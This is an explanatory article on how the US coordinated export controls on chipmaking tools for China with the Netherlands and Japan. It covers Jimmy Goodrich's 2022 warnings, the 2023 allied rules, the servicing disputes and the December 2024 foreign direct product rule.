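# Jimmy Goodrich on coordinating chipmaking export controls with the Netherlands and Japan

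## Who Jimmy Goodrich is, and why chip controls need three governments

Jimmy Goodrich is an analyst of China's technology sector. He has worked on export controls, the rules that require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad, first for the American chip industry and later as a researcher and consultant. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and some of the machines that make them, arguing that both would strengthen the Chinese military. Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines that American companies do not, so the American restrictions depend heavily on what the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies sell. Goodrich has commented on whether and how Washington can get those two governments to cooperate.

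Goodrich started his career in China, where he spent seven years in the technology sector, according to The Conference Board's profile, *Jimmy Goodrich*. He worked for Cisco Systems, the consultancy APCO Worldwide and the United States Information Technology Office, an association of American technology companies. At Cisco he was director for greater China government affairs in Beijing, according to New America's *Jimmy Goodrich*. He moved to Washington in 2012, directed China policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, and in 2015 joined the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies. As its vice president for global policy for nearly a decade, he led its work on supply chains, trade, export controls and China, and had a large part in securing the $52 billion that Congress gave the industry in the CHIPS and Science Act.

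Goodrich is now a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) and a consultant for RAND, a research organisation. He was previously RAND's senior advisor for technology analysis, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). He also advises Western technology firms, start-ups, venture capital firms and investors on China, according to IGCC's profile page, *Jimmy Goodrich*. He sits on the Strategic Council of the Silverado Policy Accelerator and on a Global Taiwan Institute task force on US-Taiwan relations. According to ITIF's *Jimmy Goodrich*, his job at the association was to advance its policy agenda with governments, so the association's statements from those years don't prove what he himself thought. His statements since leaving are his own, but he still advises companies and investors with money at stake.

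### The machines and who sells them

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips by building circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a very thin film. Another machine covers the film with a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and a lithography tool shines light through a patterned plate to form the pattern in the resist. An etching tool then carves that pattern into the film underneath. Cleaning tools strip away the leftover resist, inspection tools look for defects and check measurements, and the wafer goes back for its next layer. Polishing tools also flatten the wafer's surface dozens of times during the making of a single chip.

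Few companies can build any of these machines. The market shares below for deposition, lithography and etching are 2024 figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Those for cleaning date from about 2021 and come from Ashley Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply* names KLA as the leader in inspection.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of world sales, by home country of supplier |
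|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron, Kokusai (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron, Hitachi (Japan) | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Wet etching and cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan); Lam Research (US) | Japan 72%, US 16% |
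| Inspection | KLA (US) | KLA leads |

Companies from the three countries together take 87% of world sales in deposition, 96% in lithography and 88% in dry etching. The five largest toolmakers of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, were ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. ASML is Dutch, Tokyo Electron is Japanese and the other three are American. CSET's market shares are based on revenue that the companies report themselves and do not show where each machine went, so they are a better guide to who can build the tools than to who supplies China.

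China's own toolmakers are the obvious alternative, and their share of deposition sales rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024. But CSET found that they held less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most exacting kind, which builds up a film one atomic layer at a time. In lithography, their only foothold was 4% of sales of i-line machines, a technology from the 1980s.

The Dutch position is strongest in lithography, which is also where the three governments have had most to settle. The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the pattern a lithography machine can print. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use the shortest, and only ASML makes them. Each is roughly the size of a bus and costs around $150 million, according to a description that Lin quotes. In 2019, the Dutch government stopped granting licences to send them to China, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese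 Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, which Gregory Allen and Emily Benson wrote in early 2023.

Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is one step less advanced than EUV. These machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. By Lin's figures, ASML had 91% of this market and Nikon had the other 9%. A single exposure cannot print the features of the most advanced chips, but a fab can get finer detail than the machine was built for by printing part of a pattern, shifting slightly and printing again. This is slower, more expensive and more error-prone, but it works. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reportedly used DUV machines to make the seven-nanometre chips in Huawei's 5G phones. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of chips, and a smaller number means a more advanced one.) China was already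 cut off from EUV machines, so the open question in 2022 was whether to restrict immersion DUV machines too.

### When one country acts alone

A fab cannot skip a step in making chips, so Japan alone could stop an advanced fab by withholding a machine such as the track, which spreads photoresist on wafers. Two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the tracks for EUV and DUV lithography, according to Lin. Without a track, a fab with the best Dutch scanner and a full set of American deposition and etching tools would have no coated wafers to put in the scanner, and the etching tools would have no pattern to carve.

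That power disappears once another country sells a substitute. In dielectric etching, which cuts through the insulating layers of a chip, Tokyo Electron had 60% of the market and Lam Research 36%. If the US bars Lam from supplying a Chinese fab and Japan does nothing, the fab can order from Tokyo Electron instead. It may lose some time adapting its process, but it still gets its etching tools, and Lam loses the most. This is called backfilling, and a Japanese ban without an American one would fail in the same way.

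This was known before 2022. In *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) told Congress that controls may be ineffective where foreign sources sell the same goods, and may also put American firms at a disadvantage. They trace the problem to the early Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its main European allies set up a committee, COCOM, to coordinate their embargoes on the Soviet bloc, and a sister committee for China followed in 1952. The United States was already using pressure as well as persuasion, through a 1951 law that required countries receiving American aid to comply with American export controls.

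The Biden administration tried to limit the danger by listing only tools that, in CSIS's judgement, had no foreign substitute, which gave it some time. CSIS argued that China would probably need decades to replace the listed tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Before the rule, a Japanese firm had little reason to spend billions challenging an American market leader for a small and unprofitable share. With the Americans shut out of China, the same spending might win a large market with no rival in it. CSIS gives no calculation for its estimate of "a year or two", which looks optimistic for machines this difficult. But the incentive is hard to dispute, and American companies were already complaining about it.

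The Dutch and Japanese also feared that foreign competitors would take their place if they left the Chinese market, Benson told Ana Swanson (2023) in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*.

### What the October 2022 rule did

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, and its powers extend to anything "subject to" its regulations. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, also from the bureau, defines that as everything inside the United States, American-made goods wherever they are, and some foreign goods with a close enough connection to American parts or technology. How close that connection had to be turned out to matter a great deal for Dutch and Japanese machines.

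The rule restricted tools in three ways. First, BIS listed eleven kinds of machine that nobody may send to China without a licence. All eleven are deposition tools, narrowly described. One entry covers atomic layer deposition machines that can fill a hole with tungsten or cobalt, leaving no gap, at under 500°C, where the hole is less than 40 nanometres wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice is close to a ban. Fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries get a case-by-case review instead. BIS expected the list to produce only about fifty extra licence applications a year. The list includes no lithography machines, and American companies sell hardly any.

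The end-use control is much broader. A control of this type depends on what the buyer will do with the goods, whatever the goods are. Under the October 2022 rule an exporter needs a licence to send any item subject to the regulations, down to a spare part, if the exporter knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab that makes any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with transistors that stand up from the wafer instead of lying flat;
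- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more.

Exporters need a licence to send chipmaking tools and materials to a fab even if they do not know what it makes. The control also covers items for building chipmaking tools in China, so that Chinese toolmakers cannot simply import American components.

CSIS illustrates the combined effect with SMIC, which in 2022 had some plants making 14-nanometre chips and others making 28-nanometre and older ones. The 14-nanometre plants faced a presumption of denial on all American tools, while the 28-nanometre plants could still buy everything except the listed machines. This is a weakness because many tools can be used in both kinds of plant and the control depends on what the seller knows. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that this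 knowledge standard limits firms' liability for where their exports end up.

The US-persons rule requires American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before they ship, help to ship or service items for those same advanced fabs, even when the items are foreign and otherwise outside American jurisdiction. For machines that match the eleven listed types, the requirement applies at any site in China. An American engineer working for a Dutch toolmaker could therefore no longer repair a Dutch machine at an advanced Chinese fab without a licence, although a Dutch colleague still could.

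Washington has two main ways to control the foreign machine itself. One is the de minimis rule, under which it claims control over a foreign product when controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value, normally 25% for China. A $60 million machine would be covered if it contained $18 million of such parts (30%), but not if it contained $12 million (20%). BIS can set the threshold at zero for particular goods, and has since done so for some chipmaking tools.

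Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims control over a product made abroad, whatever its share of American parts, if certain American technology or software was used to make it, or if it came from a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, bringing under American control any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for the company. Huawei was already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

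The October 2022 rule used this instrument again for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, for supercomputers in China, and for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Those 28 are mostly supercomputing centres, chip designers, universities and surveillance companies, and they do not include SMIC. The new provision for advanced chips does not cover chipmaking tools. As Swanson reported, the measures "applied only to chips, not the machinery used to make them."

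A Taiwanese fab that used American tools to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer now needed an American licence, even if the chip never entered the United States. But ASML could still assemble an immersion DUV machine in the Netherlands, keep the American content under the threshold, send engineers who were not US persons to install it, and sell it to an advanced Chinese fab without an American licence. Tokyo Electron could do the same with an etching tool. Until BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to tools in 2024, only Dutch and Japanese law could stop such sales, and in October 2022 neither government had yet restricted them.

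## The 2022 objection and the Dutch and Japanese restrictions of 2023

On 4 November 2022, four weeks after the October rule, Goodrich told an online panel that the United States had acted alone and that its allies were not yet "on board". The Washington International Trade Association hosted the panel, and its event page, *No Chips for You! America's New Export Controls on Semiconductors* (2022), lists him as a speaker for the SIA, whose members stood to lose sales.

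Goodrich argued that American companies would become less competitive unless allies agreed to similar measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies, Industry Says* (2022). Until then, he said, the rule would "encourage the de-Americanization" of intellectual property and supply chains. A multinational choosing where to develop its technology would probably avoid the United States and look to Singapore, Malaysia, India or Australia. He added that some firms were predicting revenue declines of $1 billion to $2.5 billion. He objected to controls that restricted mainly American companies, so his objection would lose much of its force if the Dutch and Japanese adopted similar controls.

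### The association's version of the argument

The association had asked for collaboration with international partners on the day the rule came out, in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022). It gave its full reasoning in comments to BIS three months later. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) argued, in effect, as follows:

1. Foreign companies outside the rule can sell China substitutes for most of the barred goods and services, either now or eventually.
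2. Those companies earn the income that American companies lose.
3. Chip and tool companies pay for research out of sales, so the foreign companies can use the extra income to out-compete the American ones.
4. China gets the technology anyway, so the United States bears the cost and gains no security.

The objection depends mostly on its first step, which is weakest for the eleven listed deposition tools because, according to CSIS, they had no foreign substitute. It is much stronger for ordinary etching and cleaning tools, which Japanese companies already made. The association itself conceded that some goods "can be replaced overnight" while others would take many years.

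It asked BIS to persuade allied governments to adopt their own end-use controls. If that failed, it asked BIS to temporarily license American companies to supply civilian customers with whatever foreign companies could readily supply in the same quantity and quality. This would have restored the lost sales but given up control over those goods.

It was unclear whether the allies could legally do what the association wanted. In January 2022, nine months before the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022) had compared American export-control powers with those of nine other jurisdictions, including Japan and the Netherlands. None could impose a general end-use control on unlisted goods for reasons unrelated to weapons proliferation. Their control lists mostly followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 states on which goods with military uses need a licence.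 Any member, including Russia, can block a change to the Wassenaar list.

EU and Japanese law left some room for discretion. An EU country could restrict extra goods on grounds of "public security", though the association knew of none that had done so against a particular country. Japanese law was vague enough to allow controls outside the Wassenaar list, and Japanese officials sometimes informally told companies not to export something. But officials in Tokyo had said publicly that they did not think unilateral controls worked.

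A year later the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that in many cases the allies already had the authority they needed. It cited Dutch and Japanese powers to stop their citizens from helping weapons programmes, even when the goods involved were not controlled. This is compatible with the earlier statement only if a government is willing to treat work at an advanced Chinese fab as support for weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Benson's 2023 paper for CSIS suggests that US officials were thinking of this when they stressed the use of Chinese supercomputers in nuclear weapons and missile research. On that ground, the Dutch cabinet could require licences without a vote in parliament or the agreement of other EU countries.

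### The case for moving first

According to CSIS, Washington had two reasons for not waiting. Chinese chip companies expected controls and were buying tools as fast as they could, so every month of negotiation meant more machines in Chinese fabs. The Biden administration also wanted to show the allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

The association had no good answer to the objection that waiting for agreement could have delayed the controls indefinitely. American officials had been pressing the Dutch and Japanese well before October 2022, as Swanson reported, and had not yet secured restrictions on immersion DUV machines.

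But going first also gave allied companies something to gain from delay. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a congressional committee in February 2023 that some Dutch and Japanese companies had said the rule would help their business in China. He welcomed much of the rule but faulted its coordination, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*. CSIS called the decision to go first a gamble, and thought in early 2023 that it had paid off.

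### The understanding of January 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023. They did not plan to announce it, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023). The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said that day that any result might not be made "very visible". Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open. CSIS's sources said the allies had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to prevent backfilling of American tools.

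American industry doubted that this would be enough. SEMI, a trade group for chip-industry suppliers whose members include Lam Research and Applied Materials, commented on 31 January. *Dutch, Japanese curbs on chip equipment to China may not be tough* (Freifeld, 2023) reported that SEMI expected allied restrictions on specific tools to be "largely ineffective" without wider controls on advanced fabs and on the engineers who support them. Chinese fabs could otherwise keep operating with existing machines, unlisted foreign machines and foreign expertise. Willems similarly warned Congress of a possible "Pyrrhic victory" and asked for full parity with the American rule.

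### What Japan and the Netherlands restricted

Japan published a draft on 31 March 2023 that raised the number of controlled categories of chipmaking equipment from 10 to 33. Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023) list the 23 new categories in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Eleven are for depositing films, three are for etching, and the rest include equipment for lithography, cleaning, heat treatment and EUV masks. One etching category covers machines that cut holes in insulating material more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. It falls within dielectric etching, where Tokyo Electron was best placed to take Lam's sales.

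The list notably omits the tracks, or resist-coating machines, that Chinese fabs need for immersion DUV. Japan dominates the production of tracks, but the list covers only those for EUV resist, and Chinese fabs have no EUV scanners to use with them.

Japan uses a formula for lithography machines. The exporter multiplies the wavelength of the light in nanometres by 0.25 and divides by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The machine needs a licence if the result is 45 or less. With 193-nanometre light, the rule applies from an aperture of about 1.07. Dry machines, whose lenses work in air, cannot exceed 1, while immersion machines reach about 1.35, so the formula covers immersion machines, old and new, but not dry ones.

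The Dutch restrictions were narrower. ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it expected to need licences for the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models, but not for earlier ones. It expected no material effect on its finances and said the older machines served makers of mature chips well. The final rule also covered deposition tools and so affected ASM International, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*. ASM leads the market for atomic layer deposition.

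In late 2023 Nikon needed a Japanese licence to ship any immersion machine to China, while ASML could still ship its older models without a Dutch licence. The difference mattered because ASML had about nine-tenths of the immersion market.

Neither ally named China as the target. Japan requires licences for all destinations, but exporters to trusted countries can get broad permits covering many shipments. For China, they need an individual licence or a permit tied to an existing customer. The Dutch requirement applies to exports outside the EU, as Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023) explains. The Dutch government said it would judge each application on its merits, though JD Supra expected it to refuse licences for China. Since both governments decide case by case, they may still approve exports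 of listed equipment.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 7 October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Tools listed | 11 types, all deposition | 23 categories, including lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning | Most advanced immersion DUV machines; some deposition tools |
| End-use control | Any item for an advanced Chinese fab | None for advanced fabs as such; weapons-related only | None for advanced fabs as such; weapons, military and human-rights grounds |
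| Older immersion DUV machines | Not listed in 2022; some added in October 2023 | Licence needed | No licence needed in 2023; more DUV models covered from 7 September 2024 |

The last Dutch entry is from the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The allies went further than Washington on lithography, which they dominate, and matched part of the American tool list. They did not adopt the end-use control that both American trade groups had asked for, so a Japanese company could still fill in for American suppliers at an advanced fab by selling it any unlisted tool that was outside American jurisdiction.

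### The months before the rules took effect

Japan's rule took effect nine and a half months after the American one, and the Dutch rule almost eleven months after it. Buyers also knew in advance which equipment would be restricted. ASML named the affected models on 8 March 2023, nearly six months before it needed licences for them, and Japan's draft list was public for almost four months before it became binding. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that publishing early would give companies time to adapt (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023), and it gave their Chinese customers the same time to order.

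By the first quarter of 2024, Chinese fabs accounted for 45% of revenue at major Western toolmakers, nearly double their share a year earlier, according to Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024). The chief executives of ASML and ASM told investors in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and a Lam executive described "inventory stocking". Gregory Allen, who collected these remarks in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, inferred that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

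Stockpiling was only one cause of the growth in China's 2023 imports. David and Stewart (2024), in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, linked that growth to the building of fabs for older kinds of chip. These totals show a buying rush during the gap, but they combine machines that the allies were about to restrict with machines that stayed unrestricted, so they do not show how many of the restricted machines reached China.

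### Whether American toolmakers lost out

The buying rush makes Goodrich's prediction hard to test, because almost every toolmaker sold more. According to Allen, the combined China revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. ASML, Tokyo Electron and the Japanese test-equipment maker Advantest also did better in China than in the rest of the world. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, or 15% as estimated by the research firm Sanford Bernstein.

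Reinsch and colleagues, also writing for CSIS, looked at the same market and concluded that Chinese fabs were "designing out" American tools. By their figures, China made 21% of its own tools in 2022 and 40% in 2023. Chinese companies won 47% of equipment tenders from Chinese foundries between January and August 2023. According to a newspaper forecast, the Chinese company AMEC would soon have 60% of the market for one type of etching tool, up from 24% in October 2022, as Lam's sales fell.

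Part of the disagreement is about whether to count sales or market share. If a company sells $3 billion of tools in a $10 billion market, and later $4 billion in a $20 billion market, its sales have risen by a third but its share has fallen from 30% to 20%. Reinsch and colleagues accept that American sales to China grew, but report companies' complaints that sales would otherwise have grown much more. Allen's revenue figures cannot settle whether those companies are right, especially if customers were buying early.

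The gap between 15% and 40% for Chinese toolmakers is harder to explain. Allen's figure of 9.6% measures money spent, whereas a count of tenders can give a cheap cleaning tool the same weight as a scanner costing tens of millions of dollars, and Chinese companies sell mostly the less advanced machines. Reinsch and colleagues give no calculation for the 40%. Allen's range seems the safer estimate of Chinese companies' share of business by 2023, though the tender results suggest that share was rising quickly.

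They also disagree about the cause. Allen points out that China set targets for replacing foreign tools in 2015. The memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant American control applied to it, and more than 800 people worked on the effort. Reinsch and colleagues reply that Chinese fabs had long ignored such targets and bought the best foreign machines until the controls gave them a commercial reason to switch. YMTC's case gives some support to both views, since the company acted out of fear of future controls.

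The evidence is thinner on losses to allied rivals, which were central to Goodrich's warning. Several American toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that they had rapidly lost market share to companies from third countries, some of which advertised products free of American parts. Reinsch and colleagues acknowledge that public data are too scarce to show the size of the shift. The toolmakers that reported losses have an interest in saying so, and two toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study. RAND, where Goodrich has also worked, funded Allen's study.

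Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used monthly data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports of products covered by American controls with exports of unaffected products and exports to unaffected destinations. After the controls, tool exports to China rose by 139% from the EU and 65% from Japan. They found no statistically significant change in American tool exports. The American measures of November 2023 were associated with a larger increase than those of October 2022, even though the Dutch and Japanese rules were in force by then.

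This fits Goodrich's warning, but it overstates the sales that American companies lost. Much of the European increase probably came from lithography machines, which American companies hardly make. Exports from Singapore rose too, but the American companies Applied Materials and KLA both have factories there, and machines they ship from Singapore count as Singaporean exports.

That last point bears on the other half of what Goodrich said. According to Allen, the three big American toolmakers sold 1.6 times as much equipment to China in 2021 as the United States exported there, and 3.1 times as much in 2024. KLA and Applied Materials were expanding in Singapore, and Lam had built its largest factory in Malaysia. Goodrich had named both countries, but as places where companies would develop intellectual property. The move offshore had also begun before October 2022.

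The revenue losses that Goodrich relayed from companies do not appear in the totals through 2024, though they may still appear once Chinese fabs have used up their stockpiles. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave a reason to doubt that they will when he told analysts that his company plans around world demand for wafers, whichever country makes them. If China makes fewer advanced chips, fabs elsewhere will need more machines, and the same toolmakers can sell to them. That weakens the association's argument about lost research money, at least for advanced tools.

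Allen and Reinsch draw opposite policy lessons. Reinsch and colleagues would limit further unilateral controls and consider loosening some existing ones, such as those on memory chips and 14- and 16-nanometre logic, to win allied agreement. Allen thinks no concession would persuade China to rely on American tools again. In his view, partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits, so Washington should make it as expensive and complicated as it can for China to replace foreign tools.

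## Servicing, the foreign direct product rule and enforcement in 2024

An export ban only stops machines that have not shipped yet. Chinese fabs bought heavily before the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 took effect, so in 2024 the main way left to limit what they made with those machines was to cut off repairs. American officials spent much of the year asking the Netherlands and Japan to do this. They also threatened to apply American law directly to Dutch and Japanese companies. In December they wrote a rule that could do so, but it exempted shipments from both countries.

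### Why the machines need servicing

Lithography machines need constant maintenance, as Lim notes in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (2024). Servicing includes repairs, spare parts, calibration, software updates and training. Calibration matters especially to a fab that makes advanced chips on immersion DUV machines, because the fab prints a single layer in several passes that have to line up. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay". The research firm SemiAnalysis puts it at 1.5 nanometres for the main EUV machine that ASML shipped in 2021, and ASML's best immersion machine is more accurate. A machine whose alignment is off by a few nanometres may keep running but ruin the chips, so a fab without calibration could lose output well before anything breaks.

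Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said Chinese fabs could already repair the more peripheral parts themselves, according to a Bloomberg report reproduced in airfreight.news' *US is asking allies to tighten servicing of chip gear in China*. The fabs depend on the manufacturer for specially designed parts and the related software and know-how. In July 2024 Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to find both replacement parts for old equipment and engineers willing to risk American sanctions.

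American toolmakers had already lost most of this business at advanced Chinese fabs because of the US-persons rule, while Dutch and Japanese engineers could stay. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, called American toolmakers the "biggest losers" for this reason, according to Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024). Washington therefore had both commercial and security reasons to want the Dutch and Japanese engineers to leave too.

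### The request to The Hague

On 27 March 2024, Estevez made public the request that allied companies stop servicing "key components", including under contracts that predated the American update of October 2023. American officials had not expected the seven-nanometre Chinese chip in Huawei's 2023 phone. Estevez was due in the Netherlands with a delegation in early April. When reporters asked whether the Dutch had the legal authority to stop the servicing, he said the governments were still working through that, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

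Sources disagree on how much servicing the Dutch already controlled. Reuters reported in *US urges allies to ban companies from servicing key chip-making tools*, published by the South China Morning Post, that Dutch and Japanese rules did not restrict servicing machines that Chinese customers already owned. But the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, told parliament in October 2024 that companies had needed a licence since September 2023 to export specially designed parts, software and technology for the listed machines, and that this brought servicing under control as well. The Tweede Kamer published her answers as *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*.

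The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Dutch law covered what ASML sent to China but not work by a Dutch engineer already there. The Dutch government had also been granting licences. In August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government would let ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China expire. Klever would not confirm this and told parliament only that a licence requirement is not a ban.

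ASML wanted to keep servicing its machines in China. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December that servicing them would let the company keep control, according to TrendForce's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* (2024). If ASML left, he said, Chinese companies might maintain the machines themselves and sensitive information might leak. ASML earns money from servicing, but the argument has some merit. An engineer who visits regularly can see where a machine is and what the fab is doing with it. BIS guidance from the same month tells suppliers to watch for requests to service machines that someone has altered for more advanced work, and a supplier that has left the fab will not get those requests.

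But knowing where a machine is does not reduce the number of advanced chips it makes, and good servicing increases that number. In March, Estevez had wanted to withhold servicing only for components that Chinese companies could not repair themselves. This answers part of Fouquet's worry, because withdrawing that work would hurt those companies soonest and leave them the most to learn. Fouquet's argument is stronger over a longer period, if a ban gives Chinese engineers a reason to learn those repairs too.

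### Missing powers and missing will

Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston compared the export-control powers of the United States and its allies in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025), which RAND helped fund. They did not sort the gaps by cause, but their findings support the last column below.

| Type of control | What the Netherlands and Japan can do | Main cause of the gap |
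|---|---|---|
| Listing a tool | Both can do this alone, and did in 2023 | Willingness |
| Naming a buyer, as on the Entity List | Netherlands: only through EU sanctions. Japan: only buyers tied to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Missing powers |
| Restricting an end use | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Mostly missing powers |
| Restricting services | Only for weapons-related uses | How each government reads its powers |
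| Controlling goods made abroad | No real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule | Missing powers |

The American ban on servicing rests on a legal ground that the allies also have. BIS decided in October 2022 that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. CSIS calls this a novel judgement, and the allies do not share it. If they did, they could probably restrict servicing under existing law, as the Semiconductor Industry Association had suggested in early 2023. EU sanctions would be harder, since every member state must agree to them.

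Gaps in a government's legal powers can limit its export controls even when it wants to act. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export three groups of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal because Japan had no rule that covered its technology abroad.

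The Dutch government was reluctant to restrict exports, but it also had security concerns about them. An internal defence ministry memo of October 2020 concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to face advanced weapons one day. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of the company's newer immersion models. But the prime minister, Dick Schoof, said in August 2024 that he would weigh ASML's "economic interests" before restricting more. Fouquet said days later that the national-security case was getting harder to make, according to The Next Web (2024).

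Some in The Hague also doubted that Washington had shared the burden. A member of parliament from the Volt party told Klever that American companies had kept selling advanced etching tools to China after Washington pressed the Dutch to withhold EUV machines. Klever declined to discuss talks with allies, but said she wanted a level playing field.

### Two ways for American law to reach a foreign tool

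The de minimis rule depends on what a machine contains, while the foreign direct product rule depends on how it was made. Washington used the de minimis rule on ASML first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) set the threshold at zero for some older immersion machines going to advanced Chinese fabs, so one controlled American part was enough to require a licence. ASML said the rule affected only a limited number of advanced fabs.

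In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington might use the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron unless their governments tightened controls on sales and servicing. ASML's shares fell 11%, cutting its market value by $46.7 billion, and Tokyo Electron's fell 7.5%. Unnamed Japanese officials said they would not comply, according to CEPA, and Eitel thought the Dutch might push the EU towards countermeasures. American officials then suggested they would exempt both countries. The Dutch government never took up the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law against economic pressure from other states. In December Klever said she saw no reason to, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister president* (2024).

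On 6 September the Dutch government announced that, from the next day, exporters would need its permission to ship two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Until then, only the United States had restricted these models, as van Gerven (2024) explains in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*. ASML could now send all its licence applications for immersion machines to the Dutch government. The company called this a "technical change" with no effect on its financial outlook, according to TRT World.

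The change moved the licensing decision from Washington to The Hague, which could refuse more or fewer exports than Washington had. The Dutch requirement also covered parts and software for these models, and it applied whether or not the buyer was an advanced fab. Klever justified it by saying the government now understood that older machines could help make advanced chips with military uses. She also stressed that the Netherlands decides its own policy.

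### The rule of 2 December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. One covers listed advanced tools sent anywhere in China. The other covers a much wider range of tools, but only for buyers that BIS has marked with "footnote 5" on the Entity List. Sixteen buyers were marked at first, including SMIC subsidiaries and fabs connected to Huawei, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

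Both versions keep the tests of the earlier foreign direct product rules and also cover a tool that contains a component, such as a chip, from a plant whose essential equipment derives from American technology. This covers nearly every chipmaking tool, because the tools contain chips and BIS presumes that at least one American tool helped to make any given chip. A Japanese etching machine with no American parts can therefore come under American law because of a Taiwanese chip in its control system. BIS also set the de minimis threshold at zero for the covered tools if they contain an American-origin chip.

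Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions for tools shipped from their own territory. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) described the exemptions as given in exchange for related controls that both governments would announce within weeks. South Korea, which had no comparable controls, got no exemption. Fortune (2024) reported that ASML left its forecasts unchanged.

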